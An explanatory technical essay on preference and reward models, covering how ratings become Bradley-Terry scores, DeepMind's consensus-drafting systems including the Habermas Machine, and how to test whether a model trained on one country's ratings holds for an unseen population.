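# Preference models for unseen populations and the aggregation of group values

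## What is a preference model, and what makes a population unseen?

A preference model is a program that scores texts, built to give higher scores to the texts people tend to prefer. Developers ask people to rate or compare texts, then fit a neural network to their answers. The network is usually a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, with a small extra layer that outputs the score as a single number. When developers use the scores to train or steer another model, they call the preference model a reward model, and most of the technical literature uses that name.

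The method spread through the AI industry after *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) showed that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on human rankings to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Two years later, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) described the method as the main way OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made their models controllable. The raters, whom developers often hire through crowdwork platforms, are far fewer than the people affected by the results, who mostly live elsewhere. So it matters whether a model fitted to one group's ratings ranks statements correctly for everyone else.

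### From ratings to a probability

A preference model usually learns from pairs of replies, so ratings must first be converted into pairs. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reproduces an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, in which a rater scored two replies to the same question 79 and 60. For training, these scores become one record showing that the rater preferred the first reply to the second.

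More ratings give many more pairs. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that drafts statements meant to be acceptable to a small group of people who disagree. Each participant rated six drafts for agreement on a seven-point scale, and six ratings contain fifteen pairs. If someone gives 7, 6, 6, 4, 3 and 2, the two 6s tie, so that pair is dropped. Bakker and colleagues also discarded pairs whose ratings were only one point apart, because the model trained faster and performed better without them. In this example, that removes four more pairs and leaves ten.

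Converting ratings into pairs loses information about whether a person agrees with each statement. Someone who rates three statements 7, 5 and 3 produces the same pairs as someone who rates them 5, 3 and 1, although the first person agrees with two of the statements and the second with only one.

To get from pairs to scores, developers mostly use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item has some positive strength, and that the chance of a judge choosing item a over item b is a's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, a line of algebra (the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it in full) leads to

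$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(a) - r(b)))}$$

If r(a) = 1.2 and r(b) = 0.4, the difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the probability of preferring a to b is 1/1.45, or 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training uses the formula in reverse, working from people's choices to the scores. For each pair, the developer's software computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.37 if the person preferred a and 1.17 if the person preferred b. The software then adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over all the pairs. This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

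The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 1.2 alone therefore doesn't show whether people agree with a statement. Models are usually evaluated by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs kept out of training for which the model picks the statement the person preferred. Guessing gets 50%. Even a perfect model scores below 100% because people contradict their own earlier ratings. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

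*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the recorded choices as facts about what people value. Raters judge under particular instructions and time pressure and within a particular culture, two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The model learns these influences and errors together with the raters' values.

### One score for everyone, or one for each person

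A pooled preference model gives each statement one score, whoever is judging it. A personal preference model also uses information about the judge, so its score for the same statement can differ between people.

Bakker and colleagues asked a group whether the speed limit on roads should be lowered. One participant said yes, citing pollution, fuel and deaths. Another thought the current limits were mainly fine. The two would presumably choose differently between a statement that we should lower the speed limit and one that current limits are appropriate but need stricter enforcement. A pooled model gives each statement one score for everyone, so whichever statement it ranks higher, it will be wrong about one of the two people. Its penalty is lowest when the scores are equal, which predicts a 50% chance of either choice. A personal model can use what each participant wrote. It might score the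 first statement 2 points above the second for the participant worried about pollution and 2 points below it for the other, predicting that they have an 88% and a 12% chance, respectively, of choosing the first statement.

Information about the judge can come from a written opinion or, as in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), from a handful of the judge's past choices. The model in that paper learns a set of general features of a text from all the raters together, and the score for one judge is a weighted sum of those features. For a new judge, the features stay fixed and the model uses the judge's choices only to set the weights.

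How much accuracy a developer loses by pooling people's ratings into one model depends on how much those people disagree. Barreto and colleagues tested this with 120 simulated raters, whose tastes were weighted mixtures of four qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The pooled model predicted two of three new simulated users about as well as personal models did when the raters' tastes mostly overlapped, but it did no better than chance when the raters split into groups with opposite tastes. Because the raters were simulated, the experiment doesn't show which case real populations resemble.

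A pooled score is also hard to interpret. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score also depends on how the developer sampled the raters. In an invented example, 80% of younger people prefer statement a to statement b, but only 30% of older people do. If nine-tenths of the ratings come from younger people, 75% of the recorded choices favour a, and its fitted score is 1.10 higher than b's. With equal numbers of ratings from each group, the difference falls to 0.20. If nine-tenths come from older people, it is −0.62, so b ranks above a even though nobody has changed their mind. Conitzer and colleagues accordingly regard pooling as a rather opaque way of aggregating preferences, which developers adopt without having decided to.

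### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a preference model is to rank drafts written by a language model so the developer can keep the highest-scoring one. Bakker and colleagues generated 16 drafts at a time, scored each draft once for every member of the group, and used a welfare function to combine the members' scores into one score for the group.

The other main use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model produces text, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. With a personal preference model, a developer could in principle train a separate language model for every user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) says this takes a lot of computation and describes methods that need less, such as using the personal scores to guide one shared model while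 it writes.

In both uses, the order of the scores matters most. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, goes further and holds that any two preference models with the same rankings would train a language model to the same outcome. Order alone does determine which of 16 drafts is picked as the best, but the claim seems too strong for reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between scores also affects how strongly training changes the language model. A pair in the wrong order does more damage in training than in picking drafts, because the error can become part of the language model and reach every user.

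### What can be new at test time

"The model generalises" can mean at least four things, because the statement, the topic, the person and the population can each be new.

In the mildest case, only the statement is new. For example, someone has rated six drafts about speed limits, and the model has to predict how she would rate a seventh.

To test their system on new topics, Bakker and colleagues clustered their 2,922 questions by subject and kept 302 of them, covering 14 topics, out of training. For example, a model might train on questions about food taxes and then be tested on who should own the railways. Participants' average rating of the system's statements was higher than their average rating of one another's written opinions 78% of the time on familiar topics and 76% of the time on the held-out ones. This is good evidence that the whole system, drafting and ranking together, works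 on new topics.

In the same experiment, the researchers recruited new participants for each session. Barreto and colleagues explicitly distinguish predictions about raters who supplied training data from predictions about users who did not. In their view, a pooled model only appears to predict the preferences of new users, by treating each one as the average rater.

All of Bakker and colleagues' participants, however, came from the United Kingdom, which the researchers name as a limit on their findings. If they had tested the trained model with people in Brazil, the population would have been new too. An unseen population is one whose members gave none of the training ratings. A country, language, age group or religious outlook can define it. "Unseen" refers only to ratings, so the underlying language model may well have processed plenty of text by and about Brazilians, which is one reason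 to hope that some of its rankings would also hold for them.

A model that predicts well for new people from the pool it was trained on may still fail for a new population. Testing on new people from the same pool works like a poll, so the measured accuracy is an estimate for the rest of that pool but not for anyone outside it. In the invented example above, a pooled model trained only on the young ranks a above b. It is right about 80% of new young people but only 30% of old people, and more testing on the young would not reveal this difference.

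Real differences are often milder. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* also reproduces survey answers on whether the United States should re-establish diplomatic relations with Cuba: 79% approved in Chile and 54% in Mexico. Among people who gave a view, a model that always predicted approval would be right about 91% of Chileans and 69% of Mexicans. It would be much less accurate in Mexico, even though approval is the more popular answer in both countries. A model can therefore predict a group's favourite answer correctly and still be wrong about many of its members, and neither kind of prediction establishes what the group ought to choose.

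A personal model has more information to work with, but it still has the problem. It learns a link between what people write and what they prefer, and that link may hold in one population but not in another. Someone in Britain who writes that speed limits are fine as they are is endorsing a limit of 70 miles per hour on motorways. Someone in Germany who writes the same sentence is endorsing long stretches of motorway with no limit. The model receives the same text from both people, even though they would accept different statements.

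A model that predicts known raters' preferences on new statements may have learned those raters' quirks, which don't help it predict a stranger's preferences. Even if it does well on strangers, it may have been tested only on topics where most people agree. High accuracy can also come from pairs in which nearly everyone prefers one text because it is better written. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) controls for this by using pairs of equal general quality that differ only in how well they fit the particular user. Current preference models struggle with these pairs.

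### Ratings from one country, statements for another

Suppose a developer is choosing value statements, sentences that describe how an AI system should behave, for a product with users in many countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares the public datasets of ratings that the developer could use. HH, a well-known collection of judgments about helpful and harmless replies, holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, all in English. It does not record who made each choice, so the developer can't fit a personal model to each rater. PRISM has 1,500 raters, but only 1% of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

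One candidate statement might be that the assistant should draw on a grieving user's faith when offering comfort, and a rival might be that it should give only secular advice. Zhang and colleagues use a very similar case to illustrate two groups of users with different values. They also surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about which chatbot replies they preferred. They found wide disagreement within each country, so a developer cannot predict, for example, one set of preferences that all Brazilians share.

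The developer can still use the preference model to score every statement on the list. The scores rank the statements, but the model was fitted to the crowdworkers at home, and nothing in the scores shows that the intended readers are different people. The scores also don't show which statements are acceptable, because the training pairs included no cut-off for acceptability. To check whether the ranking holds in Brazil, the developer needs to compare the model's predictions with ratings from Brazilians. The developer also needs to ask them whether they would accept the top statement at all.

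## How is a model trained to predict whether one person will agree with a statement?

Two DeepMind systems, published in 2022 and 2024, each include a model trained to predict whether one person will agree with a statement. Both used Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model that newer models have long since surpassed, so they are now of interest mainly for their methods and the human ratings collected for them.

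### Collecting opinions and ratings

Bakker and colleagues built the 2022 system to draft group statements. They recruited people in the United Kingdom through a crowdsourcing site and put them in groups of four or five. Each session covered four political questions. For each question, participants had five minutes to write their own opinion in 10 to 200 words, and the website stopped them from pasting in text. A version of Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters then drafted statements from the question and the group's opinions while the participants waited.

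Participants rated the statements one at a time on two seven-point scales. One measured agreement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The other measured how well the statement was written, whether or not the participant agreed with it. The researchers used the quality ratings to choose examples for training the drafting model and the agreement ratings to train the preference model.

To collect training data, the researchers showed each participant six statements per question. The drafting model had written two of them from three group members' opinions, two from four and two from five, so that the finished system could handle groups of different sizes. Some participants therefore rated statements written without using their opinions, and the researchers did not tell them this.

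One group's ratings show why this prediction is hard. Four people discussed whether smoking should be banned in the home. Three opposed a ban, and the fourth wanted smoking banned everywhere. One draft proposed a ban only in homes with children. The fourth person rated it 2, "disagree". One of the opponents, who had written that the government had no business banning things in people's homes, rated it 6, "agree". Someone who knew only each person's side would probably have guessed the reverse.

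### Removing inconsistent raters

Participants rated every statement twice, in two different random orders. This let the researchers measure each person's consistency with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. In the version they used, a near miss counts against a rater less than a large change of mind:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average gap between the person's two ratings of a statement}}{\text{average gap if the ratings were matched at random}}$$

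Suppose someone's two ratings of the same statement differ by half a point on average, and pairing their ratings at random would give an average gap of two points. Their kappa is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. If their two ratings differed by a full point on average, their kappa would be 0.5.

In the early data, participants fell into two clusters, one consistent and one not, separated at about 0.6. Bakker and colleagues used that value as the threshold, which kept 1,028 (67%) of the 1,524 people who supplied training data.

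The threshold was meant to remove inattentive people, but it can also remove an attentive person who likes nearly everything. If someone gives almost every statement a 6, pairing their ratings at random might produce an average gap of only 0.3 points. Small inconsistencies averaging 0.2 points would then lower their kappa to 0.33.

Removing inconsistent raters also raises the noise ceiling, because the people who remain contradict themselves less. The researchers applied the same threshold to the people who tested the finished system and kept 69% of them. Their results therefore describe fairly consistent raters, while a system in public use would also have to serve less consistent people.

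### Turning the ratings into a score

Six ratings form 15 pairs, and Bakker and colleagues trained only on pairs whose ratings were at least two points apart. They also tried removing only exact ties, but the stricter rule produced a better model, even when the test included pairs one point apart. They don't explain why, but the repeated ratings suggest that a one-point gap may be an accident, since people often shift by a point between two readings of the same statement. Training on such a gap would teach the model an order that the person might reverse a few minutes later.

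The first round of data collection produced 6,639 usable pairs and the second 3,795, and the final preference model was trained on all 10,434. That is about ten pairs for each person who passed the consistency test, although someone who rated six statements on each of four questions could supply up to 60. Some pairs are missing because the researchers set aside a fifth of the questions for validation. Most of the others were presumably left out because people had rated the two statements within a point of each other. Data collection cost about £46,000 in all, including the tests of the finished system.

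The preference model is a second copy of Chinchilla, and its input is a short text containing the question, one person's opinion and one statement. The model doesn't receive the other members' opinions, so a person's predicted score doesn't depend on who else is in the group. To score a statement for five people, the software runs the model five times, changing only the opinion each time.

The researchers trained only the last 25 layers of the network. They stopped before the model had gone through all the pairs once, because its predictions on the validation questions had stopped improving. They attribute this to heavy overlap among the pairs. Each rated statement can appear in up to five pairs, so the model had been trained on most statements several times before it had gone through every pair.

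Bakker and colleagues then measured pairwise accuracy on questions kept out of training. They compared the model with six simple rules, such as choosing the longer statement or the one that shares the most words with the person's opinion. The model beat all six, so it had learned more than to favor length or repeated wording. The second round of data added only about one percentage point of accuracy, which is one reason the researchers stopped collecting data after that round.

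The comparison leaves out a pooled preference model trained on the same pairs without the opinions. Such a model could also beat the six rules by learning which statements British participants tend to like. The accuracy test therefore doesn't show how much including each person's opinion improved the model's predictions.

### Choosing among 16 drafts

A preference model can only choose from the drafts it is given, so Bakker and colleagues also trained the model that writes them. They collected statements with an average quality rating above 5, which gave 3,880 over the two rounds, and fine-tuned Chinchilla to produce more like them. (The paper's main text gives the cut-off as 6, but according to the appendix that applied only to the validation examples.) They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted drafts that took a range of positions, with the preference model choosing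 between them.

The software shuffled the opinions before the drafting model wrote each of the 16 drafts, which made the drafts more varied. The main version of the system averaged the members' predicted scores for each draft and showed the group the draft with the highest average.

In an invented example, one draft has predicted scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, an average of 0.8. A second draft has scores of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.7. The system picks the first, although the fifth member would prefer the second. A rule based only on the lowest score would pick the second. The researchers also tried such a rule but did not find a reliable difference in how people rated the results.

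### What the ranking step added

The main test on familiar topics used new questions from subjects that had appeared in training. A total of 530 people, in groups of five, rated statements from four systems without being told which system wrote each one. One was the full system, and another used the same drafting model but showed its only draft, with no ranking. The other two used the original Chinchilla with a written prompt, one with three worked examples and one with none.

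Participants first rated a plain proposition, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." In about half the rounds, at least one member of the group took the opposite side from the rest.

| System | Statements that divided the group less than the proposition did | Rounds in which every member at least somewhat agreed with a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, best of 16 drafts | 65.6% | 40.8% |
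| Same drafting model, no ranking | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Prompted, three examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Prompted, no examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

Ranking raised the share of rounds with unanimous support by about nine percentage points. Fine-tuning the drafting model did not raise it by itself, since the unranked version did no better than the prompted ones. The nine-point estimate is not very precise, because the 95% intervals for the full system (35.4% to 46.2%) and the unranked system (26.8% to 36.9%) overlap slightly.

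Most of the gain in strength of agreement came from fine-tuning the drafting model. In the researchers' statistical model, fine-tuning raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49% over prompting with examples, and ranking the statements raised them by another 13%. Fine-tuning seems to have made the statements more agreeable overall, while the preference model helped to find the ones that nobody in the group opposed.

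In a separate experiment with 224 people, groups gave the full system's statements a higher average rating than the prompted model's statements 79.9% of the time when the prompt included examples and 82.0% of the time when it didn't. The full system's advantage over the unranked version was much smaller. Bakker and colleagues describe it as similar to the advantage over a version built from 1.4-billion-parameter models, which the full system beat 59.4% of the time.

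They also concede that they don't know exactly why people preferred the ranked statements. People rated those statements "excellent" for quality more often too, so the preference model may partly have been choosing better-written drafts. But people may rate a text as better written when they agree with it.

The last comparison was with human writing. In groups of four, 189 people rated three statements from the system and the opinions of the other three members. People gave the statements a higher average rating than the opinions 78% of the time. An average can hide one excellent opinion among two poor ones, so the researchers also compared each person's favourite statement with their favourite opinion, and the statement was rated higher 65% of the time. Even this is a fairly easy test, because the participants had written their opinions to say what they thought and had no reason to look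 for wording that the others would accept.

### What the Habermas Machine changed

A fairer test needed people who were trying to write something the whole group could accept. Much of the same team ran one with a successor called the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

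The new system kept a 70-billion-parameter drafting model but used a personal preference model with only 1.4 billion parameters. Earlier experiments had suggested that small models could do well at this task. When Bakker and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models for both drafting and ranking, using data collected with the large models, the small models together beat the large prompted models about three times in four.

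Participants now ranked the statements as well as rating them, and the researchers converted the rankings into training pairs. They also trained the preference model to predict whether a person would rate a statement's quality as high or low.

The largest change was in how the system used the predictions. The 2022 system averaged scores across people, which assumes that a two-point difference means the same for everyone. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call this assumption questionable and point out that people could exploit it by exaggerating how much they like or dislike an option. The Habermas Machine instead uses the scores only to predict how each member would rank the 16 drafts, then holds a simulated election in which every predicted ranking has equal weight.

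The election uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. If the majorities form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories that connect the drafts.

Tessler and colleagues chose this method because near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which matters when one model has written all 16 from the same opinions. For example, three of five members might want to keep the current speed limits and two might want to lower them, while the drafts include three similar versions of "keep" and one of "lower". If only first choices counted, each version of "keep" might get one vote and "lower" would win with two. In pairwise comparisons, "lower" loses to every version of "keep" by three votes to two.

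The researchers also added a round of critiques. The group ranked several of the system's statements, and each person privately wrote a short critique of the winner. The drafting model then wrote revised statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The preference model used each person's opinion and critique to predict how they would rank the revisions. After the group ranked the revised statements, each person chose between the first winner and the revised one. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time.

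Tessler and colleagues tested whether people favour a later statement simply because they have put more work into it. They ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that never received the critiques. Participants ranked statements higher when the system had used their critiques, even after the researchers controlled for length, so the critiques themselves had improved the statements.

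### The comparison with human mediators

For this test, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they were trained to write group statements and earned a bonus for each one that the group preferred to the machine's. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine, with no critiques of either. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

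The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected both the rankings and the ratings. Participants still said they agreed more with the machine's statements after controlling for length. That control applies to the agreement ratings, so it doesn't show what the 56% would have been with statements of equal length. A panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions.

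The result is modest and applies to the whole system. The mediator offered one text, while the machine's text had already won a simulated election against 15 others. Testing how well the preference model works requires a comparison that removes only that model. Tessler and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, and according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. In the 2022 system, fine-tuning the drafting model had done more for average agreement. The two systems differ in too many ways to say what caused the change.

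### Could a prompted model replace the trained one?

Training a preference model requires thousands of paid ratings. It would be cheaper to give a current chatbot someone's opinion and ask how that person would rank the draft statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that the whole Habermas Machine could be built by prompting chatbots.

The researchers tried this for the prediction step with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model that was far larger and newer than their trained 1.4-billion-parameter predictor. Gemini predicted people's rankings better than chance but always significantly worse than the small trained model, according to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong that summarises the test from the *Science* article's supplement.

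According to the explainer, the researchers used Gemini to rank the drafts in two ways. In one, they gave it all the drafts and asked it to rank them. In the other, they gave it the question and the person's opinion, then measured the probability it assigned to the words of each draft. The second method can rank a draft too low because its wording is unusual, even if the person wouldn't mind the wording.

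Tessler, Evans and colleagues attribute the small model's success mainly to its training on human preferences for this task. That advantage may not hold against today's models, which are several generations beyond Gemini 1.5 Pro. DeepMind published the questions and human ratings in 2024, so the comparison would be easy to repeat. But a newer model may have been trained on that data, so a fair test would need fresh ratings.

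Later work has tested prompted models on a smaller scale. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used data from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. The researchers gave a chat model part or all of a person's opinion and measured the probability it then assigned to each statement. These probabilities matched the person's ratings better when the model received more of the opinion, so the model was drawing on what that person had written. But the test covers only one topic, on which people divide into fairly clear camps. A model could partly predict the ratings by working out which side a person is on, which would have been little help with the ban on smoking near children. The test also doesn't compare the prompted model with a trained predictor.

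A predictor, whether trained or prompted, takes the place of asking the person directly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the Habermas Machine as inferring how much each participant supports each statement, while other systems ask. Inference makes it practical to compare 16 drafts in seconds. In the *Science* experiments, participants ranked the few statements they were shown, so their votes could overrule the predictions at that stage.

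A developer who replaced those real votes with prompted models would also risk overstating how much people agree. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replayed each discussion with language models, giving each model one participant's initial answer. In a comparison covering 98 of the groups, the simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 percentage points with models in ordinary chat mode and 44 with models in reasoning mode. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while the models almost always did, but the gaps were almost the same when Shao matched the groups for participation.

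These figures don't measure the Habermas Machine's errors, because a logic puzzle has a right answer and the Habermas Machine predicts rankings without simulating any discussion. If prompted stand-ins for people are also too agreeable about political statements, they will still rank the drafts correctly as long as they overstate agreement equally for every draft. Even then, they could make the winning draft look acceptable to people who would reject it.

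## How can accuracy on an unseen population be tested?

A developer needs ratings from Brazilians to find out whether a preference model trained on British ratings works in Brazil. The developer also needs something to compare the model's accuracy with, because 66% could be poor or close to the best possible.

### Holding out a whole population

Published tests often hold out people but not populations. Ouyang and colleagues split their hired raters into five groups, trained a preference model on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating through the groups. They report accuracies of 72.4% for raters in the training groups and 69.6% for raters outside them. (Their appendix gives the higher figure for the outside raters, probably by mistake.) The gap is less than three points, but all the raters came from the same pool, so this is evidence only about new people from that pool. It is still better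 than testing a model on the people who trained it, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called "perilous".

For Brazil, the developer would train one model on British ratings, then show Brazilians the same questions and statements, translated where necessary, and collect their ratings. A second model would train on some of these Brazilians. Both models would then predict the choices of the remaining Brazilians. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

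| Model trained on | Tested on new people from | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Britain | 74% |
| Britain | Brazil | 66% |
| Brazil | Brazil | 68% |

The British model's accuracy drops eight points in Brazil, as the first two rows show. A model trained on Brazilians does only two points better there, so most of the drop comes from Brazilians being harder to predict on these statements. If the last figure were 74%, the lack of Brazilian ratings in the British model's training data would account for the whole drop.

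The comparison is fair only if both models get similar amounts of training data. A Brazilian model trained on too few ratings would do badly and make the British one look good by comparison. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), which studied how well language models predict citizens' choices between policy proposals, cut the larger group to the size of the smaller one. If the training data included 70 people with one characteristic and 30 with another, the researchers used all 30 and a random 30 of the 70.

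Small samples are an obstacle. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* fine-tuned a general reward model separately on PRISM ratings from each of seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. This is close to the local comparison needed here, but it left out several other countries because they had too few participants. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset of values from several countries, describes PRISM's samples as too small to train any country-specific models.

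Using the same statements everywhere matters because some pairs are easier to predict than others. If Britons and Brazilians rate different statements, a gap in accuracy may come from the statements. In Community Alignment, a dataset released by Zhang and colleagues, at least ten people responded to each of 2,582 prompts, and they describe it as the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap. *PLURAL* keeps only the prompts written by Community Alignment's participants, who were asked to raise something that reflected their values. This leaves 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, enough to train a local model, but presumably discards most of the shared prompts.

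Ratings should also be new, so that neither model has trained on them. For a similar reason, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) drew most of the questions in *RewardBench 2* from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots.

### Calculating the noise ceiling

A model trained on ratings from the population shows how accurate current methods can be with local data. People rate inconsistently, which limits the accuracy of any model, and this limit can differ between populations.

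Suppose a person has a stable preference between two statements, and the choice they record matches it with probability q. If they make the comparison twice, the two choices agree when both match the preference or both miss it. The rate of repeat agreement, A, is therefore

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

A model that always picked the true preference would match the recorded choice with probability q, so q is the noise ceiling. The ceiling is 90% when repeat agreement is 0.82, and 80% when it is 0.68.

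A model with 72% accuracy in both populations scores 22 points above guessing, out of a possible 40 in the first and 30 in the second. If the model's errors are unrelated to people's slips, its accuracy is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p is how often the model picks the true preference and q is how often people do. Solving for p gives about 78% in the first population and 87% in the second, so the model predicts the less consistent population better despite having the same accuracy in both. These figures are illustrative, but the lower agreement rate does occur in practice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time.

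Seventy-five comparisons are too few to estimate the ceiling precisely. Even if all of them were independent, the 95% interval for agreement would run from about 57% to 79%, so the ceiling could be anywhere between 69% and 88%. The participants could also answer "about the same", an option the formula leaves out.

More generally, the formula assumes people are equally reliable on every pair, so it tends to overstate the ceiling when some pairs are much closer than others. Suppose people always repeat their choice on half the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Repeat agreement is 75%, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. But the best possible model gets all of the first half right and half of the second, so its accuracy is 75%. A developer can reduce this error by estimating agreement separately for easy and difficult pairs.

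Few datasets allow even the rough calculation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the widely used ones rarely include repeated ratings of the same output by the same person. PRISM has a few accidental repeats, and in one of them a person scored the same reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model at both 87 and 54. A developer will usually have to pay for repeated ratings, and should use the same rule for removing careless raters in both populations so the ceilings are comparable.

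Asking a language model to play each person twice is no substitute. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people gave the same answer to questions from the General Social Survey 80% of the time after two weeks, while simulations of those people repeated their own answers about 95% of the time. (Many of the questions had more than two options, so the formula above doesn't apply to these figures.)

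Where people disagree, a pooled preference model has a lower maximum accuracy than a personal one. If 80% of people truly prefer statement a and everyone records their preference correctly 90% of the time, 74% of the recorded choices will favour a. No pooled model can do better than 74% on that pair, while a personal model could reach 90%. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) estimated this kind of limit for recorded speech by measuring the share of listeners who agreed with the majority on pairs with a clear winner. The limit was 88.7% in one dataset and 76.4% in another, so equal scores on the two would not show equal skill.

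Researchers sometimes underestimate how accurate a model can be when raters disagree. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit at 60% to 70% on some older datasets because raters disagree. If those figures are how often two raters agree, the limit is too low. When 80% of people choose *a* over *b*, two random people agree only 68% of the time, but a model that always picks *a* is right 80% of the time.

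### How many people to ask

Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% in Britain to 65% in Brazil. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent pairs needed in each population:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.65\times0.35)}{(0.70-0.65)^2} \approx 1{,}370$$

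But a model's results on pairs judged by the same person are not independent, because a model that misunderstands someone will probably get several of their choices wrong. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated answers as independent understates the error. A standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per person and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on those pairs. With 15 pairs per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.4, so the developer needs about 3,290 pairs, or 220 people, in each country.

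This calculation is illustrative, and the assumed correlation of 0.1 may be too low. If the 15 pairs come from six ratings, one unusual rating affects five of the pairs. With a correlation of 0.3, the required number of people rises to about 475. Correlations can be much higher in other settings. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models attempted each programming task 13 times, and the same correction gave multipliers from 2.4 to 12.4.

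Collecting more pairs from each person helps much less than recruiting more people. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 15 to 60 pairs per person reduces the number of people needed only from 220 to about 160, and no number of pairs brings it below 137. The statements need to vary too. If all 220 people rate the same six statements, the test gives a good estimate for those six but little information about any others.

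Comparing the British and Brazilian models on the same Brazilians takes fewer ratings, because the hard pairs are the same for both models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) bases its sample-size formula on this kind of paired comparison. Suppose only the Brazilian model is right on 10% of pairs, and only the British model is right on another 5%. Detecting the five-point difference then takes about 460 independent pairs instead of 1,370. This comparison also isolates the effect of the missing Brazilian ratings, so a developer with a small budget should prioritize it.

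None of these calculations gives the number of populations to test. A sample of two thousand Brazilians would give a precise estimate of the model's accuracy in Brazil, but a claim that the model works in unseen countries in general requires tests on several countries, each held out in turn.

### From individual choices to a group's ranking

A developer choosing a statement for a whole population may care more about finding the statement most people prefer than about predicting each person's preference. Two models with the same pairwise accuracy can rank the statements in opposite orders.

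If 600 of 1,000 people prefer statement a to statement b, a personal model that predicts each person's preference correctly 70% of the time will on average predict a for 420 of those 600 and for 120 of the other 400. The predicted result is then a win for a by 540 to 460, which understates the real margin. But if the model's errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and it ranks a first more than 99% of the time.

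Suppose instead that the model is biased toward b. It correctly predicts the preferences of all 400 people who prefer b but only 300 of the 600 who prefer a. Its accuracy is again 70%, but it predicts that b wins by 700 to 300, and adding more people won't correct the error. This kind of error is the greater danger in an unseen population, because a model that has learned one country's preferences may make the same mistake about nearly everyone in another.

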